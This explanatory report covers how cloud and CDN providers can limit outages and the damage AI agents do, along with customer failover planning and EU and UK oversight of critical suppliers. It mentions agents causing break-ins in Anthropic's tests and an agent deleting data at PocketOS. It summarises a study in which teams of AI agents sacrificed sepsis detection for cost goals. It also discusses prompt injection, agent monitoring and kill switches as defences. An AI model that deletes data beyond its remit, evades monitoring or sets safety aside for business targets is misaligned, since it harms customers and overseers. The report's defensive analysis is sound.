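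The cases don't show how often such mistakes happen, because nobody publishes the number of changes that agents make without trouble. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That total includes runs that never reached the internet, so the rate among those that did must be higher. In every one of those runs, the model had instructions to attack something, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary work such as adjusting a bank's servers.

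It is also uncertain whether agents could break into a major provider. Hugging Face shows that they can get into a real company with real defences, and Zero Energy shows that they can find a route nobody planted. A large provider has more security staff and probably fewer exposed credentials, but it also has more employees, suppliers and old systems to protect. The evidence justifies preparing for such a break-in, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

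### Agents that diagnose outages

Agents also help engineers repair failures. One of the most detailed accounts, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), describes how an Amazon team uses Kiro to investigate alarms in the service that connects Kiro's users to AI models.

One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from a model were stopping halfway. The agent checked how many customers were affected, ruled out other explanations and, after 13 minutes and 35 seconds, posted a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a software bug or a shortage of capacity. It also recommended what to do next. The engineer on duty read this and decided what to do.

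In another case, the agent matched each error to the part of the system that had handled the request and found that 96.5 percent came from just two of the service's isolated units. This led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system. An engineer could have done the same analysis, but probably not during an incident on a weekend night.

The team reports that 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls only read data. Its access to AWS accounts is read-only, and the team can require approval for its other actions. In an investigation of 200 calls, about six do something other than read, such as posting to a ticket. Even a small share of such calls can be dangerous, since a single call did the damage at PocketOS. The read-only access matters more because it prevents the agent from deleting an environment, even if the agent concludes that deletion is the best repair.

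The time such an agent could save depends on the outage. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, finding the cause took about two of the three hours, so a correct diagnosis 15 minutes after the first alert might have shortened the outage to a little over an hour. A faster diagnosis alone would have helped much less in AWS's October 2025 outage, where recovery took most of the time.

These are one team's accounts of its own successes, published on the website of the product it uses. Somarouthu does admit failures. The agent saves engineers' corrections and loads them into every later session, but at one point the system accepted any pending text as a lesson. A wrong lesson could mislead every agent working on the next outage. When a case is ambiguous, the team asks models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. This should help, although different models often make the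 same mistakes.

The agent also seems to depend on the service it investigates. It runs on the same version of Kiro that Amazon sells to customers, and the team maintains the service behind Kiro, so a complete failure of that service would probably stop the agent too.

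## Limiting damage inside a provider

Read-only access keeps Amazon's diagnostic agent from deleting anything, but an agent that repairs or configures systems has to be able to change them, so the provider must limit what the agent may change and how far a wrong change can spread. The best-documented recent attempt to limit the spread is Cloudflare's Code Orange programme, which followed the company's two global outages in late 2025 and was finished in spring 2026.

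### What an agent may change

An agent that updates DNS records for a provider's customers could use a credential that expires after 30 minutes and lets it edit, but not delete, the records of the one customer who asked for the change. A mistake or a stolen credential would then affect only that customer. The agent could get around these limits if it could grant permissions, so no agent should be able to widen its own rights or create accounts for other agents.

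Permissions also tend to grow as people find new uses for an agent. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes how Agent Lee, the AI assistant in Cloudflare's customer dashboard, went from giving advice to making changes, including to DNS records and encryption settings.

Separate agents should handle reading and writing. If the reading agent can't change anything, instructions that an attacker has planted in its material can do damage only through what it passes to the writing agent. The writing agent should therefore accept only fixed fields, such as a record name and a new address, and no free text. This restriction would not stop an incorrect address that fits the required format.

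Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) describes a single portal that connects its employees' agents to company tools and logs every action. The log helps investigators but doesn't stop a bad action. Cloudflare also checks identity and permission for each request to an internal tool. When an engineer there released a misconfigured tool, only that tool was exposed. The company then built a control that can keep new tools unreachable until someone sets an access policy. Blocking access until then would also be a sensible default for tools that agents build.

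Requiring a second person to approve changes catches some mistakes, but it takes time. If agents make 200 changes a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewing takes almost 17 hours a day, and tired reviewers will soon approve everything. Reviewing only the ten changes that delete data or affect many customers takes 50 minutes. Approval also makes a break-in harder, unless the intruder can impersonate both people. Someone who controls the identity provider may be able to do that, so the second approval should require something the identity provider can't issue, such as a physical security key.

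A limit on deletions per hour works without judging whether each deletion is legitimate. With a limit of 20 an hour, Cloudflare's February 2026 clean-up job would have stopped at 20 address blocks instead of about 1,100. The limit has to cover all accounts together, because 50 agents with a limit of 20 each could still delete 1,000 blocks. It also has to raise an alarm, because an intruder withdrawing 20 blocks an hour could remove all 4,306 in about nine days.

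Counting deletions doesn't help when a single deletion is a disaster, as it was at PocketOS. For databases and backups, the provider can delay permanent deletion instead. The data disappears from view immediately, but the provider keeps it for, say, seven days, and no agent can shorten that period.

Amazon planned a similar limit for its own automation after the October 2025 outage, in which faulty health checks took working equipment out of service. The limit, which AWS calls velocity control, restricts how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause it to stop using a zone. It is meant for cases where most of the equipment is healthy, which won't always be true. Suppose a load balancer uses three equal zones and may remove only one. If two zones really fail, it keeps sending half of its requests to failed servers. Without the limit, it would send everything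 to the last zone, which would then have three times its normal load and might fail too.

### Checking and releasing the change

Once an agent has permission to make a change, the next defence is to check that change. The code behind both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages did not allow for invalid input. Cloudflare has since written the Codex, a mandatory rulebook for its programmers. One rule bans a programming shortcut that crashes the program when an expected value is missing, except in tests and build scripts. Another requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in the expected state. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped the faulty code in both cases before deployment.

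That is probably true, but the company wrote the rules after it knew what had gone wrong. The February 2026 outage, which began with an empty filter value, happened while the programme was under way. Rules like these mostly prevent repeats of known mistakes, and they do little against an intruder, who can write a harmful change that follows all of them.

Staged rollout is meant to catch mistakes that nobody predicted. Cloudflare already had a system for releasing software this way, in which each team defines what counts as success, how fast the release should proceed and what to do if it fails. Applying it to settings took each team a lot of work, so many didn't. The company built Snapstone, which packages a settings change, releases it gradually, watches for errors and automatically reverses the change if they appear. Cloudflare expects that a bad bot file like the one in November 2025 would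 now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

That is Cloudflare's own prediction. The company also says its settings changes go out gradually "in most cases", which leaves exceptions. Teams have to identify a dangerous kind of setting before they can bring it into Snapstone, and one they overlook may cause the next outage.

Automatic reversal also works only for faults that produce a clear signal. Suppose the first stage receives 10,000 requests a minute, of which ten normally fail. A fault that breaks 28 percent of requests adds 2,800 errors a minute and is obvious. A fault that breaks one request in 10,000 adds only one, so the release continues. A change that secretly copies customers' traffic to an intruder adds none. An intruder can also delay the damage until after the last stage. Staged rollout therefore protects well against an agent's mistakes but poorly against a hostile agent.

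### Separate customer groups

Gradual release works better if the provider's customers don't all depend on the same running copy of its software. Cloudflare has divided Workers, its service for running customers' programs, into several independent copies, one of which handles only free customers. New versions go to the free customers first and reach the most critical groups last and more slowly. Cloudflare started more than 50 such releases in one week in spring 2026. It is still extending this arrangement to its other systems.

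If a provider splits its customers into 20 equal groups, a fault that stays in one group affects 5 percent of them. The division fails when the groups share a component, such as a control plane or a database. Microsoft's regional units did not contain the email outage of November 2026. An agent with write access to every group's systems is another shared component. Each group should have its own credentials so that one mistake or stolen password cannot affect all 20.

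Free customers are also an imperfect test group because they have fewer features and, at Cloudflare, a separate set of firewall rules. A fault in something that only paying customers use will not appear in the free group, however long the provider waits. Each later group therefore needs its own waiting time.

### Fail stale, open or closed

Some bad changes will get through anyway, so the software that receives them needs a safe way to fail. Cloudflare now prefers to fail stale, which means keeping the last settings that worked. If its bot filter received an unreadable file today, it would keep using the old one. If it had no old file, it would fail open and let visitors through unchecked. For other products, Cloudflare decided case by case whether to fail open or to fail closed, which blocks traffic.

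Failing stale is usually the safest response to a mistake, but the old settings may still give access to an account that an administrator has just disabled. Failing stale also failed at Azure Front Door in October 2025 because the saved copy was bad. An intruder can get past a filter that fails open by crashing it, while any fault in a filter that fails closed causes an outage.

The right choice can differ between two pages of the same website. A web application firewall (WAF) filters out requests that look like attacks. In October 2026, Cloudflare let customers write WAF rules for requests whose security checks have malfunctioned (Cloudflare, *WAF Release*, 2026). A bank could use such rules to keep its branch opening hours visible but block logins whenever the check for stolen passwords isn't working.

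### Signing keys and emergency access

A stolen signing key gets around most of these measures, because an intruder who can forge tokens doesn't need to release a change. Providers can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs tokens without releasing the key. The server sends the device a token's contents and gets back a signature. Microsoft once suspected that its stolen key had been in a file saved during a crash. A server that never holds the key can't save it in such a file, and an agent can't copy it into a log by mistake.

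An intruder who controls the server can still get signatures from the device, but only until the provider cuts off access. If tokens last an hour, the last forged token expires within an hour of the cutoff. A copied key would keep working until the provider retired it. The device can also count its signatures. If it has signed 1,000,050 tokens and the provider has records of issuing only 1,000,000, then 50 tokens are unaccounted for.

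The protection fails if someone keeps a backup copy of the key outside the hardware, or if an intruder can change the device's settings. An agent might reasonably have permission to start a routine key replacement, but it should not be able to export a key or delete one that is still in use.

Engineers also need repair tools that work when the provider's own products don't. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with the same products it sells, so a global outage can lock out the people who have to end it. Before the programme, only a handful of people had break-glass access, an emergency way in that works when the normal sign-in doesn't, and it gave them access to only a few tools. Cloudflare reviewed which tools its engineers need for monitoring, debugging and changing the network, and built backup sign-in routes for 18 key services. After exercises in small teams, more than 200 staff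 took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

A backup route can have its own hidden dependencies, and drills are the best way to find them. Drills should test recovery as well as login. AWS built the program that updates its DNS records to have few dependencies so that it could help in any recovery, but that program got stuck in October 2025. AWS has since started building tests for the recovery of its server leases.

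Giving more people emergency ("break-glass") access speeds up repairs but also makes break-ins easier. If each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance a year of having their credentials stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 0.5 percent for five people and 18 percent for 200. The provider can reduce the danger by requiring a physical key, sounding an alarm at every use and ending the access after an hour or so. Agents should not have break-glass access, because an agent told to restore service might treat any obstacle as an emergency.

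| Measure | Against a mistaken agent | Against a hostile agent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Strong | Strong | The agent can grant itself more |
| Separate agents for reading and writing | Moderate | Moderate | Planted instructions pass from one to the other |
| Approval by a second person | Moderate | Moderate | Reviewers stop reading, or one intruder poses as both people |
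| Deletion limits and delays | Strong | Moderate | An intruder works slowly or changes the limit |
| Automatic checks on the change | Moderate | Weak | The change is valid but wrong |
| Staged rollout with reversal | Strong | Weak | The harm is delayed or causes no errors |
| Separate customer groups | Strong | Moderate | One account or system reaches every group |
| Fail stale, open or closed | Strong | Mixed | The saved copy is bad, or an intruder forces the filter open |
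| Signing keys in hardware | Strong | Strong against theft | An intruder requests signatures while inside |
| Break-glass access | Speeds up repair | Speeds up repair | An intruder uses it |

The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested these measures side by side against AI agents.

### When protection has to reach everyone at once

Staged rollout is safe only when a change can wait. But when researchers or attackers find a new flaw in widely used software, every hour of waiting leaves customers open to attack.

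This happened in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. An attacker could use either flaw to run programs on a server without signing in. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026, a team at Calif used AI to help build working attacks.

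PHP's developers planned a coordinated release of the fixes, but details leaked. They had to publish early, and some websites shut down as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes. PHP's security team said when it released the fixes that it had not seen a working exploit in use. Both accounts can be true if the early attempts failed.

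Cloudflare switched on firewall rules against the attacks at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, before the fixes came out, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026). The rules examined both requests and replies, so they could stop an attack or keep stolen data from leaving (Cloudflare, 2026). The rules were on by default, so most website owners behind Cloudflare did not have to do anything.

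Concentration lets the developers of a popular program warn a few large providers about a flaw in confidence, whereas warning millions of website owners would also alert attackers. In July 2026, the developers of WordPress, the software behind many websites, told Cloudflare and other infrastructure companies about two serious flaws before publishing them. Cloudflare had firewall rules in place for free and paying customers at 17:03 UTC on 17 July. Molteni, Choi and colleagues stress in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities* that such rules only reduce the risk until the owner installs the fix. The rules don't protect customers who have set their firewall to record attacks without blocking them.

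The PHP rules weren't perfect either. They took effect more than three days after the first known attempts. According to its *Changelog*, Cloudflare revised them on 28 and 30 October after reports from researchers taking part in a hacking challenge. The first versions therefore probably missed some attacks. Whittaker writes that a wave of mass hacks was largely averted, but many owners also installed the fixes or took their sites offline, so it isn't clear how much the rules contributed.

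Cloudflare wrote in June 2026 that new firewall rules still reach its whole network in under 30 seconds, even after it had finished slowing the rollout of most other settings. It first tests many routine rules by letting them record matching requests without blocking them. But all eight new emergency rules in its log from late August to mid-October 2026 went straight to blocking. The test can show that a rule would block legitimate visitors, but it doesn't protect the server from a rule that crashes it, because the server runs the rule either way. It also doesn't find every problem before blocking starts. On 15 September, Cloudflare reversed a change it had made three weeks earlier to a rule that had gone through this test.

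A rough calculation can help a provider decide how long to take to release a new security rule. Suppose 200 services are behind the provider, attackers would break into 2 percent of them a day without the rule, and each break-in loses 200 service-hours. Delay then loses 800 service-hours a day, or about 33 an hour. If the rule has a 5 percent chance of stopping all 200 services for 25 minutes, releasing it everywhere at once has an expected loss of about four service-hours, so an hour's wait is too long. A five-minute staged release loses about three service-hours to delay and almost none to faults, provided any fault shows up within five minutes.

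With these figures, waiting is worthwhile for up to about seven minutes. If attackers were breaking in ten times as fast, the limit would be 45 seconds, and an immediate release would probably be better. Such a rule is therefore usually worth testing for a few minutes but rarely worth delaying for days.

### Rules for emergency changes

A provider can keep a fast route for real emergencies if it restricts what may use it:

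1. Only narrow, familiar kinds of change qualify, such as adding a blocking rule in an established format. Turning off a test tool, which set off Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, would not qualify.
2. The change still goes to a small group of servers first, for a few minutes, unless attackers are already breaking in faster than that allows.
3. Engineers prepare the reversal beforehand and make sure it works even if the change breaks the network.
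4. Two people approve the release. An agent may write the rule but may not declare the emergency, because an intruder could otherwise use a false emergency to avoid every other check.
5. Permission to skip the normal stages covers one change and then ends.

Cloudflare offers something like the last rule to customers of Durable Objects, its product for programs that keep running between requests, including AI agents. A running program normally has up to five minutes to finish its work before it switches to new code. During an incident, a customer can order an immediate switch for a single release, and the default delay applies again to the next release.

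Faster fixes can't replace these limits. Some security teams already aim to install a fix within two hours of a flaw's publication, according to a sysdesign-wiki summary of Cloudflare's May 2026 post on Project Glasswing. For that project, Cloudflare used Anthropic's Mythos and other AI models to look for weaknesses in its own live code. It concluded that the design around a flaw matters more than the speed of the fix, partly because it takes time to test whether a fix breaks anything else. When Cloudflare let an AI coding assistant write its own fixes, some repaired the original bug but broke other code that depended on it.

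In the June follow-up, Cloudflare asks how far an attacker can get with one identity, path or credential before something else stops them. The reasoning applies to any provider, though Cloudflare's advice isn't neutral because it sells most of the products it recommends. If one stolen credential opens only one tool, the provider can take a few more hours to test the fix.

### Whether AI can review AI changes

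When agents write more changes than people can read, providers will want other agents to review them. This is inexpensive, but the reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious mistake and the reviewer misses 10 percent of mistakes. If its errors are independent of the writer's, one change in 1,000 gets through with a serious mistake. If it misses half of the mistakes because it shares the writer's misunderstanding, and 10 percent of the rest, 5.5 in 1,000 get through.

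Teams of agents have a further problem, even when no single agent is at fault. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on alignment. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause and tested whether review would help.

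In one of their tests, an AI project manager divided a job among eight AI programmers, all running the same Claude model. The team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the result showed which one the team put first.

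With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these measures reliably closed the gap.

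The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. The problem seems to be that agents in a team kept to their own parts. They were less likely to test the complete program or fix a harm they noticed. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found a harm and tried to fix it, the average gap across the models fell from 24 points to 4.

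A second test, in which the agents built a news recommender, supports this less clearly. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at three points, and the agents' tendency to stay within their own parts consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the tasks involved running a network. Reviewers from a different company might do better, but the study didn't test them.

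The sepsis result is still consistent with how providers fail. Cloudflare's database change in November 2025 was correct by itself, and a reviewer who checked only that change would have approved it. A provider that uses AI reviewers should make one of them responsible for how each change affects the whole network, and have it run the change on a realistic test system. But the safety lead in the sepsis study could edit every file, which conflicts with narrow permissions. A provider could let the reviewer block any change but not edit files, although nobody has shown that a veto alone works as well.

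AI review is weaker still against a hostile agent. An attacker who has planted instructions in the material the first agent reads may be able to plant some for the reviewer too. A fixed limit on deletions avoids this problem because it applies whatever explanation the agent gives.

Cloudflare uses AI review more cautiously. Its AI reviewers compare all new code with the Codex, and anything that seems to break a rule goes to additional human review. A false alarm wastes some of a person's time, but if the AI reviewer misses a mistake, the code gets no additional review and Cloudflare still depends on its later defences.

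## What customers and regulators can do

Customers can't inspect a provider's code or decide what its agents may change. They can arrange for something else to take over when the provider fails, and regulators can require both sides to prepare. For a bank, the preparation has four steps:

1. List the services that must keep running and how long each could be down. Card payments might tolerate ten minutes, and the mortgage calculator a week.
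2. Trace the critical dependencies of each service, including the accounts and tools that staff would need to repair it.
3. Choose a substitute for each dependency, or record a decision to accept the outage.
4. Rehearse the switch with the usual provider disconnected, time it, and rehearse the return.

The list of dependencies should include the ways staff communicate. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the shipping company Maersk and the stock exchange operator Euronext had communication problems during the Microsoft outage of November 2026. A bank that kept its switching instructions only in its Microsoft mailboxes might not have been able to read them.

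A company can rehearse switching to a substitute provider to find out whether the switch is fast enough. Suppose staff need five minutes to notice a failure, 20 to decide what to do, ten to find someone with the right password and five to change the DNS record. If other companies' DNS systems store the old record for an hour, the last customers regain service after 100 minutes. Cutting the storage time to one minute reduces the outage to 41 minutes. That is still too slow for card payments, which would need two providers running all the time.

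### Providers in parallel and in series

A second provider adds protection only if either one can do the job alone. If a bank needs two services that each work 99.9 percent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both work at once only 99.8 percent of the time (0.999 × 0.999). If either is enough, the bank is down only when both fail at once, or one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001).

| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime a year |
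|---|---|---|
| One provider | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Two providers, both needed | 99.8% | 17.5 hours |
| Two providers, either is enough | 99.9999% | 32 seconds |
| Either is enough, but they share 10% of their failures | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| The same pair behind a switching service that works 99.95% of the time | 99.94% | 5.3 hours |

A company that buys DNS from one firm, a CDN from another and servers from a third to spread its risk only adds points of failure, because it needs all three. The switching service in the last row also adds a point of failure, on a smaller scale, and accounts for most of the remaining downtime.

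Buying DNS and CDN from the same firm exposes a customer to fewer separate failures, but it can leave the customer unable to switch during an outage. When Cloudflare failed on 18 November 2025, some sites couldn't switch away because Cloudflare also ran their DNS, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2025). A customer can avoid both problems by using two DNS providers, at least one of them independent of the CDN.

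### Five kinds of substitute

| Substitute | Cost | Protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second DNS provider | Low: another subscription, and work to keep the records identical | A DNS provider that stops answering | The first provider gives a wrong answer, or both hold the same bad record |
| Second CDN | Moderate to high: two contracts and two sets of security rules | A CDN outage | The customer's own servers can't handle the extra load |
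| Another cloud region | High: copied data and spare servers | The loss of one region | Systems that the regions share fail, or the other region is full |
| Another cloud company | Usually the highest: software and staff for two platforms | The failure of a whole cloud company | Both clouds depend on the same sign-in, release system or agent |
| Emergency accounts | Low: a few physical keys and regular drills | An identity provider's outage | Nobody has tested the accounts, or an intruder steals one |

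DNS lets a customer list name servers from two providers, so a lookup that gets no answer from one goes to the other. Bowers and Zittrain found that few of the busiest sites did this, even after the Dyn attack of 2016. More than half of those that added a second provider had relied on Dyn alone, so companies seem to have learned mainly from their own outages.

A second DNS provider doesn't help if the first one gives a wrong answer. When AWS emptied DynamoDB's record in October 2025, its DNS servers kept responding, but with no address. Resolvers accept an empty response as valid, so they don't try another provider.

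Phokeer recommends that governments, banks and other essential services use several CDNs and let visitors reach their sites' own servers directly when a CDN fails. Switching to another CDN or to direct access can overload those servers. If the usual CDN answers 90 percent of requests from stored copies, the site's servers handle the other 10 percent. A standby CDN starts with no copies, so at first the servers could get up to ten times their normal load. Sending the standby a small share of traffic every day keeps its copies fresh and shows that it works.

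A backup region has to be far enough from the main one that the same event is unlikely to damage both. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Haranas, and a company that used one country as the backup for the other could have lost both. Amazon's customers had to move their work to other data centres. Customers that wait until a disaster to rent space may find none, as some Google customers did in London.

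Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several cloud companies' systems at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). This avoids a rushed move to another provider, but the software has to work on every platform, and the copies of the data have to agree. If the connection between two clouds breaks and both keep accepting payments, a customer could spend the same £100 twice, so a bank using this setup must decide beforehand which cloud will stop accepting payments.

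The bank's emergency accounts should sign in to its cloud, CDN and DNS providers without going through its identity provider. These accounts don't help if a provider's own login page is down, as Cloudflare's was in November 2025. For that case, the bank can keep offline an API token that can change only its traffic settings.

Whether the expensive options are worthwhile depends on how much an outage costs. Haranas cites an estimate by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that a high-impact outage costs $1.85 million an hour on average. At that rate, a second region that costs $1 million a year pays for itself if it prevents 33 minutes of downtime a year. A company that loses $20,000 an hour would have to prevent 50 hours of downtime a year to break even, so it would probably do better with a second DNS provider and tested backups.

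A second provider does not protect a customer from its own agent if the agent can change settings at both. If a bank's agent deletes a DNS record at both providers, the bank has the same outage it would have had with one. Using separate credentials for each provider limits this risk. So does waiting an hour after changing one provider's settings before changing the other's, although the settings will differ in the meantime.

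### Switching in a hurry

Some customers bypassed Cloudflare during its November 2025 outage, but they lost its filtering too. Aaron Turner of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, told Krebs on Security that several prominent sites seemed to have done this during a period of about eight hours. Their own software may have had weaknesses that Cloudflare had shielded from attack for years, and attackers could see from public DNS records that the protection was gone.

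Suppose bots try 1.2 million stolen passwords a day on a bank's login page, and the CDN blocks 99 percent of the attempts. Over eight hours, 4,000 attempts get through, compared with 400,000 without the CDN's filter. If one password in a thousand is correct and the bank has no second check, the bots get into four accounts with the filter and 400 without it.

Turner was warning about possible break-ins, not reporting confirmed ones. One company he worked with had a huge increase in logged activity and was still trying to separate attacks from noise. But the risk is large enough that a bank should decide in advance which pages may run without the filter. The page with branch opening hours can, but the login page should stay offline until a second filter is ready, because a few hours without online banking do less harm than hundreds of stolen accounts.

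The bank also needs to undo the emergency changes. Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber advised companies to check which protections they turned off and for how long, who approved the changes, and whether staff moved work to personal devices or opened new accounts. Any of these changes can leave the bank open to attack after the main provider is back. If the bank's own server addresses became public during the switch, it should change them or block all traffic that doesn't come through the CDN.

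An AI agent could make the switch faster than staff, but it should choose only among arrangements that each have their own filter and that staff have already tested.

### AI companies as customers

AI companies use the same infrastructure as everyone else. ChatGPT and Claude both relied on Cloudflare, and when it had an outage in November 2025, many of their users couldn't reach them even though nothing was wrong with the models.

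During the Microsoft outage of November 2026, an AI agent writing code could probably carry on, but one answering email could not. *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic reported problems with the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to Microsoft 365. *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show* (Mawson, 2026) describes the failures as intermittent. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was also disrupted.

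AI companies are also becoming critical suppliers. Haranas's list of the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026 includes a series of Claude outages in August and an outage of Google's Gemini. A company that relies on an agent for essential work needs a backup model, and should test it on the same tasks because the two models may use tools differently. For the most urgent tasks, such as switching CDNs, staff should be able to do the work by hand.

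Engineers who reach a diagnostic model through their own company's CDN would lose access to it if the CDN went down, so they need a direct connection to the model or a smaller model on their own machines.

### Monitoring and stopping agents during an outage

An agent, the system that monitors it and the control that stops it may all depend on the same provider. If the provider fails completely, the agent stops too, which is usually safe until it restarts. A partial failure is more dangerous, because the agent may keep working while nobody can see or stop it.

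Parts of this have already happened. API tokens kept working during Cloudflare's login failure in November 2025. During the Microsoft outage a year later, Deutscher reported trouble with Intune, which administrators use to manage employees' devices. A company might have been unable to use Intune to lock a laptop and stop the agent running on it.

One remedy is to give the agent permission for only a few minutes at a time. The monitoring system renews the permission while the system is working, and the agent's credentials expire if no renewal arrives. If an agent takes one action a second and the monitoring system is down for 8.8 hours a year across three outages, the agent could take almost 32,000 unmonitored actions that year without this limit. Five-minute permissions would reduce that to at most 900.

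The services the agent uses have to enforce the limit, because a misbehaving agent might ignore it. The limit also adds a dependency, since the agent now stops whenever the monitoring does. A sudden stop can do harm in the middle of a task, such as moving a database, so the agent should work in small steps that staff can finish or undo.

Staff also need a way to stop the agent without going through the shared provider. They could use an emergency account to cancel the agent's credentials at each service, or block its connections at the company's own network. The network block won't work if the agent runs in somebody else's cloud.

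A company can test these arrangements in an afternoon. It can cut off the monitoring system and measure how long the agent keeps acting, then disconnect the identity provider and ask the engineer on duty to stop the agent. After a real outage, the company should restore monitoring before it restarts the agents, because the agents may have a backlog of work and out-of-date information.

### The EU's oversight of suppliers to finance

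A bank can prepare for its own outages, but only a regulator can see how many banks plan to move to the same substitute provider. In the EU, three financial authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, do this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). It has applied since January 2025.

Financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The European Supervisory Authorities used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical, based on their importance to the financial system, the functions they support and how easily firms could replace them. Each supplier could object before the final decision, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The registers can reveal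 suppliers of internal systems, which a scan of websites would miss.

On 18 November 2025, the authorities designated 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services. The authorities then set up joint examination teams and prepared to charge the companies fees from 2026, according to PwC Legal (2026).

An authority that oversees a designated supplier can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. Its recommendations can cover how the supplier releases updates, which subcontractors it uses and how it avoids creating single points of failure. If the supplier withholds information or refuses an inspection, the authority must impose a daily penalty after at least 30 days. The maximum is 1 percent of average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion,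 that is about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

These penalties don't apply to a supplier that rejects a recommendation. It has to explain why, and if the explanation is inadequate, the authority names it publicly. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service, as the law firm Arendt explains in *ESAs release guide on DORA oversight of critical third-party providers*. That threat is weak when banks have no other provider, because the order could cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Second providers therefore protect the banks and make the regulators' powers more credible.

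DORA also requires important financial firms, selected by regulators, to test their live systems at least every three years by having specialists imitate real attackers. Financial firms also need plans for leaving suppliers that support their critical functions. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that some clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers to guarantee trades, are under pressure to go further and use more than one cloud company.

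Another benefit is better data, because firms have to report major incidents. According to the legal publisher Chambers, failures at suppliers caused about 29 percent of the incidents reported in 2025, and about 10 percent were cybersecurity incidents. These figures don't account for how much damage each incident did, so one outage that stops 50 banks may matter more than its share suggests.

### The UK's critical third parties

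The UK began overseeing its first critical third parties, the British or European cloud subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, on 13 July 2026. On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply financial firms with services such as investment software, market data and payments.

The Treasury designates the companies, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. According to HM Treasury (2024), these regulators can set and enforce rules for the companies and investigate them. These powers go further than the EU's recommendations. The rules require designated companies to map what their important services depend on, test whether they could keep those services running through severe disruptions, and report serious incidents to the regulators and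 affected customers.

The oversight covers only the resilience of services that matter to the whole financial system, and designation is not a licence or a mark of approval, as the regulators stress in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Hospitals and courts that use the same cloud may benefit from any improvements, but the regulators can't set rules on their behalf. Banks remain responsible for their own suppliers.

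### The US position

The US seems to have no comparable scheme for designating critical technology suppliers to the financial sector. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. A rule that took effect in 2022 requires these companies to notify their bank customers of computer incidents that disrupt, or are likely to disrupt, those services for at least four hours. A three-hour outage, like Cloudflare's in November 2025, might not meet that threshold.

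In 2021, Bowers and Zittrain considered comprehensive cybersecurity legislation a distant prospect in the US. They suggested that the government start with its own purchasing. It could, for example, buy only from online services that have a second DNS provider, which would encourage suppliers to add one without a new regulator.

### Objections from industry

Cost was one of the main disagreements when the UK regulators consulted on their rules. Suppliers wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while financial firms wanted suppliers to be more accountable and share more information, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The government replied that it will designate few companies and oversee only their most important services. The regulators are still deciding how to charge for overseeing suppliers and have asked for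 views by 19 January 2027.

European regulators may have limited control over American cloud providers, even though the Dora third-party list includes some EU subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). A subsidiary can hand over documents and pay penalties, but engineers in the US may run the systems that every region shares. Regulators can still put pressure on a provider through its European customers.

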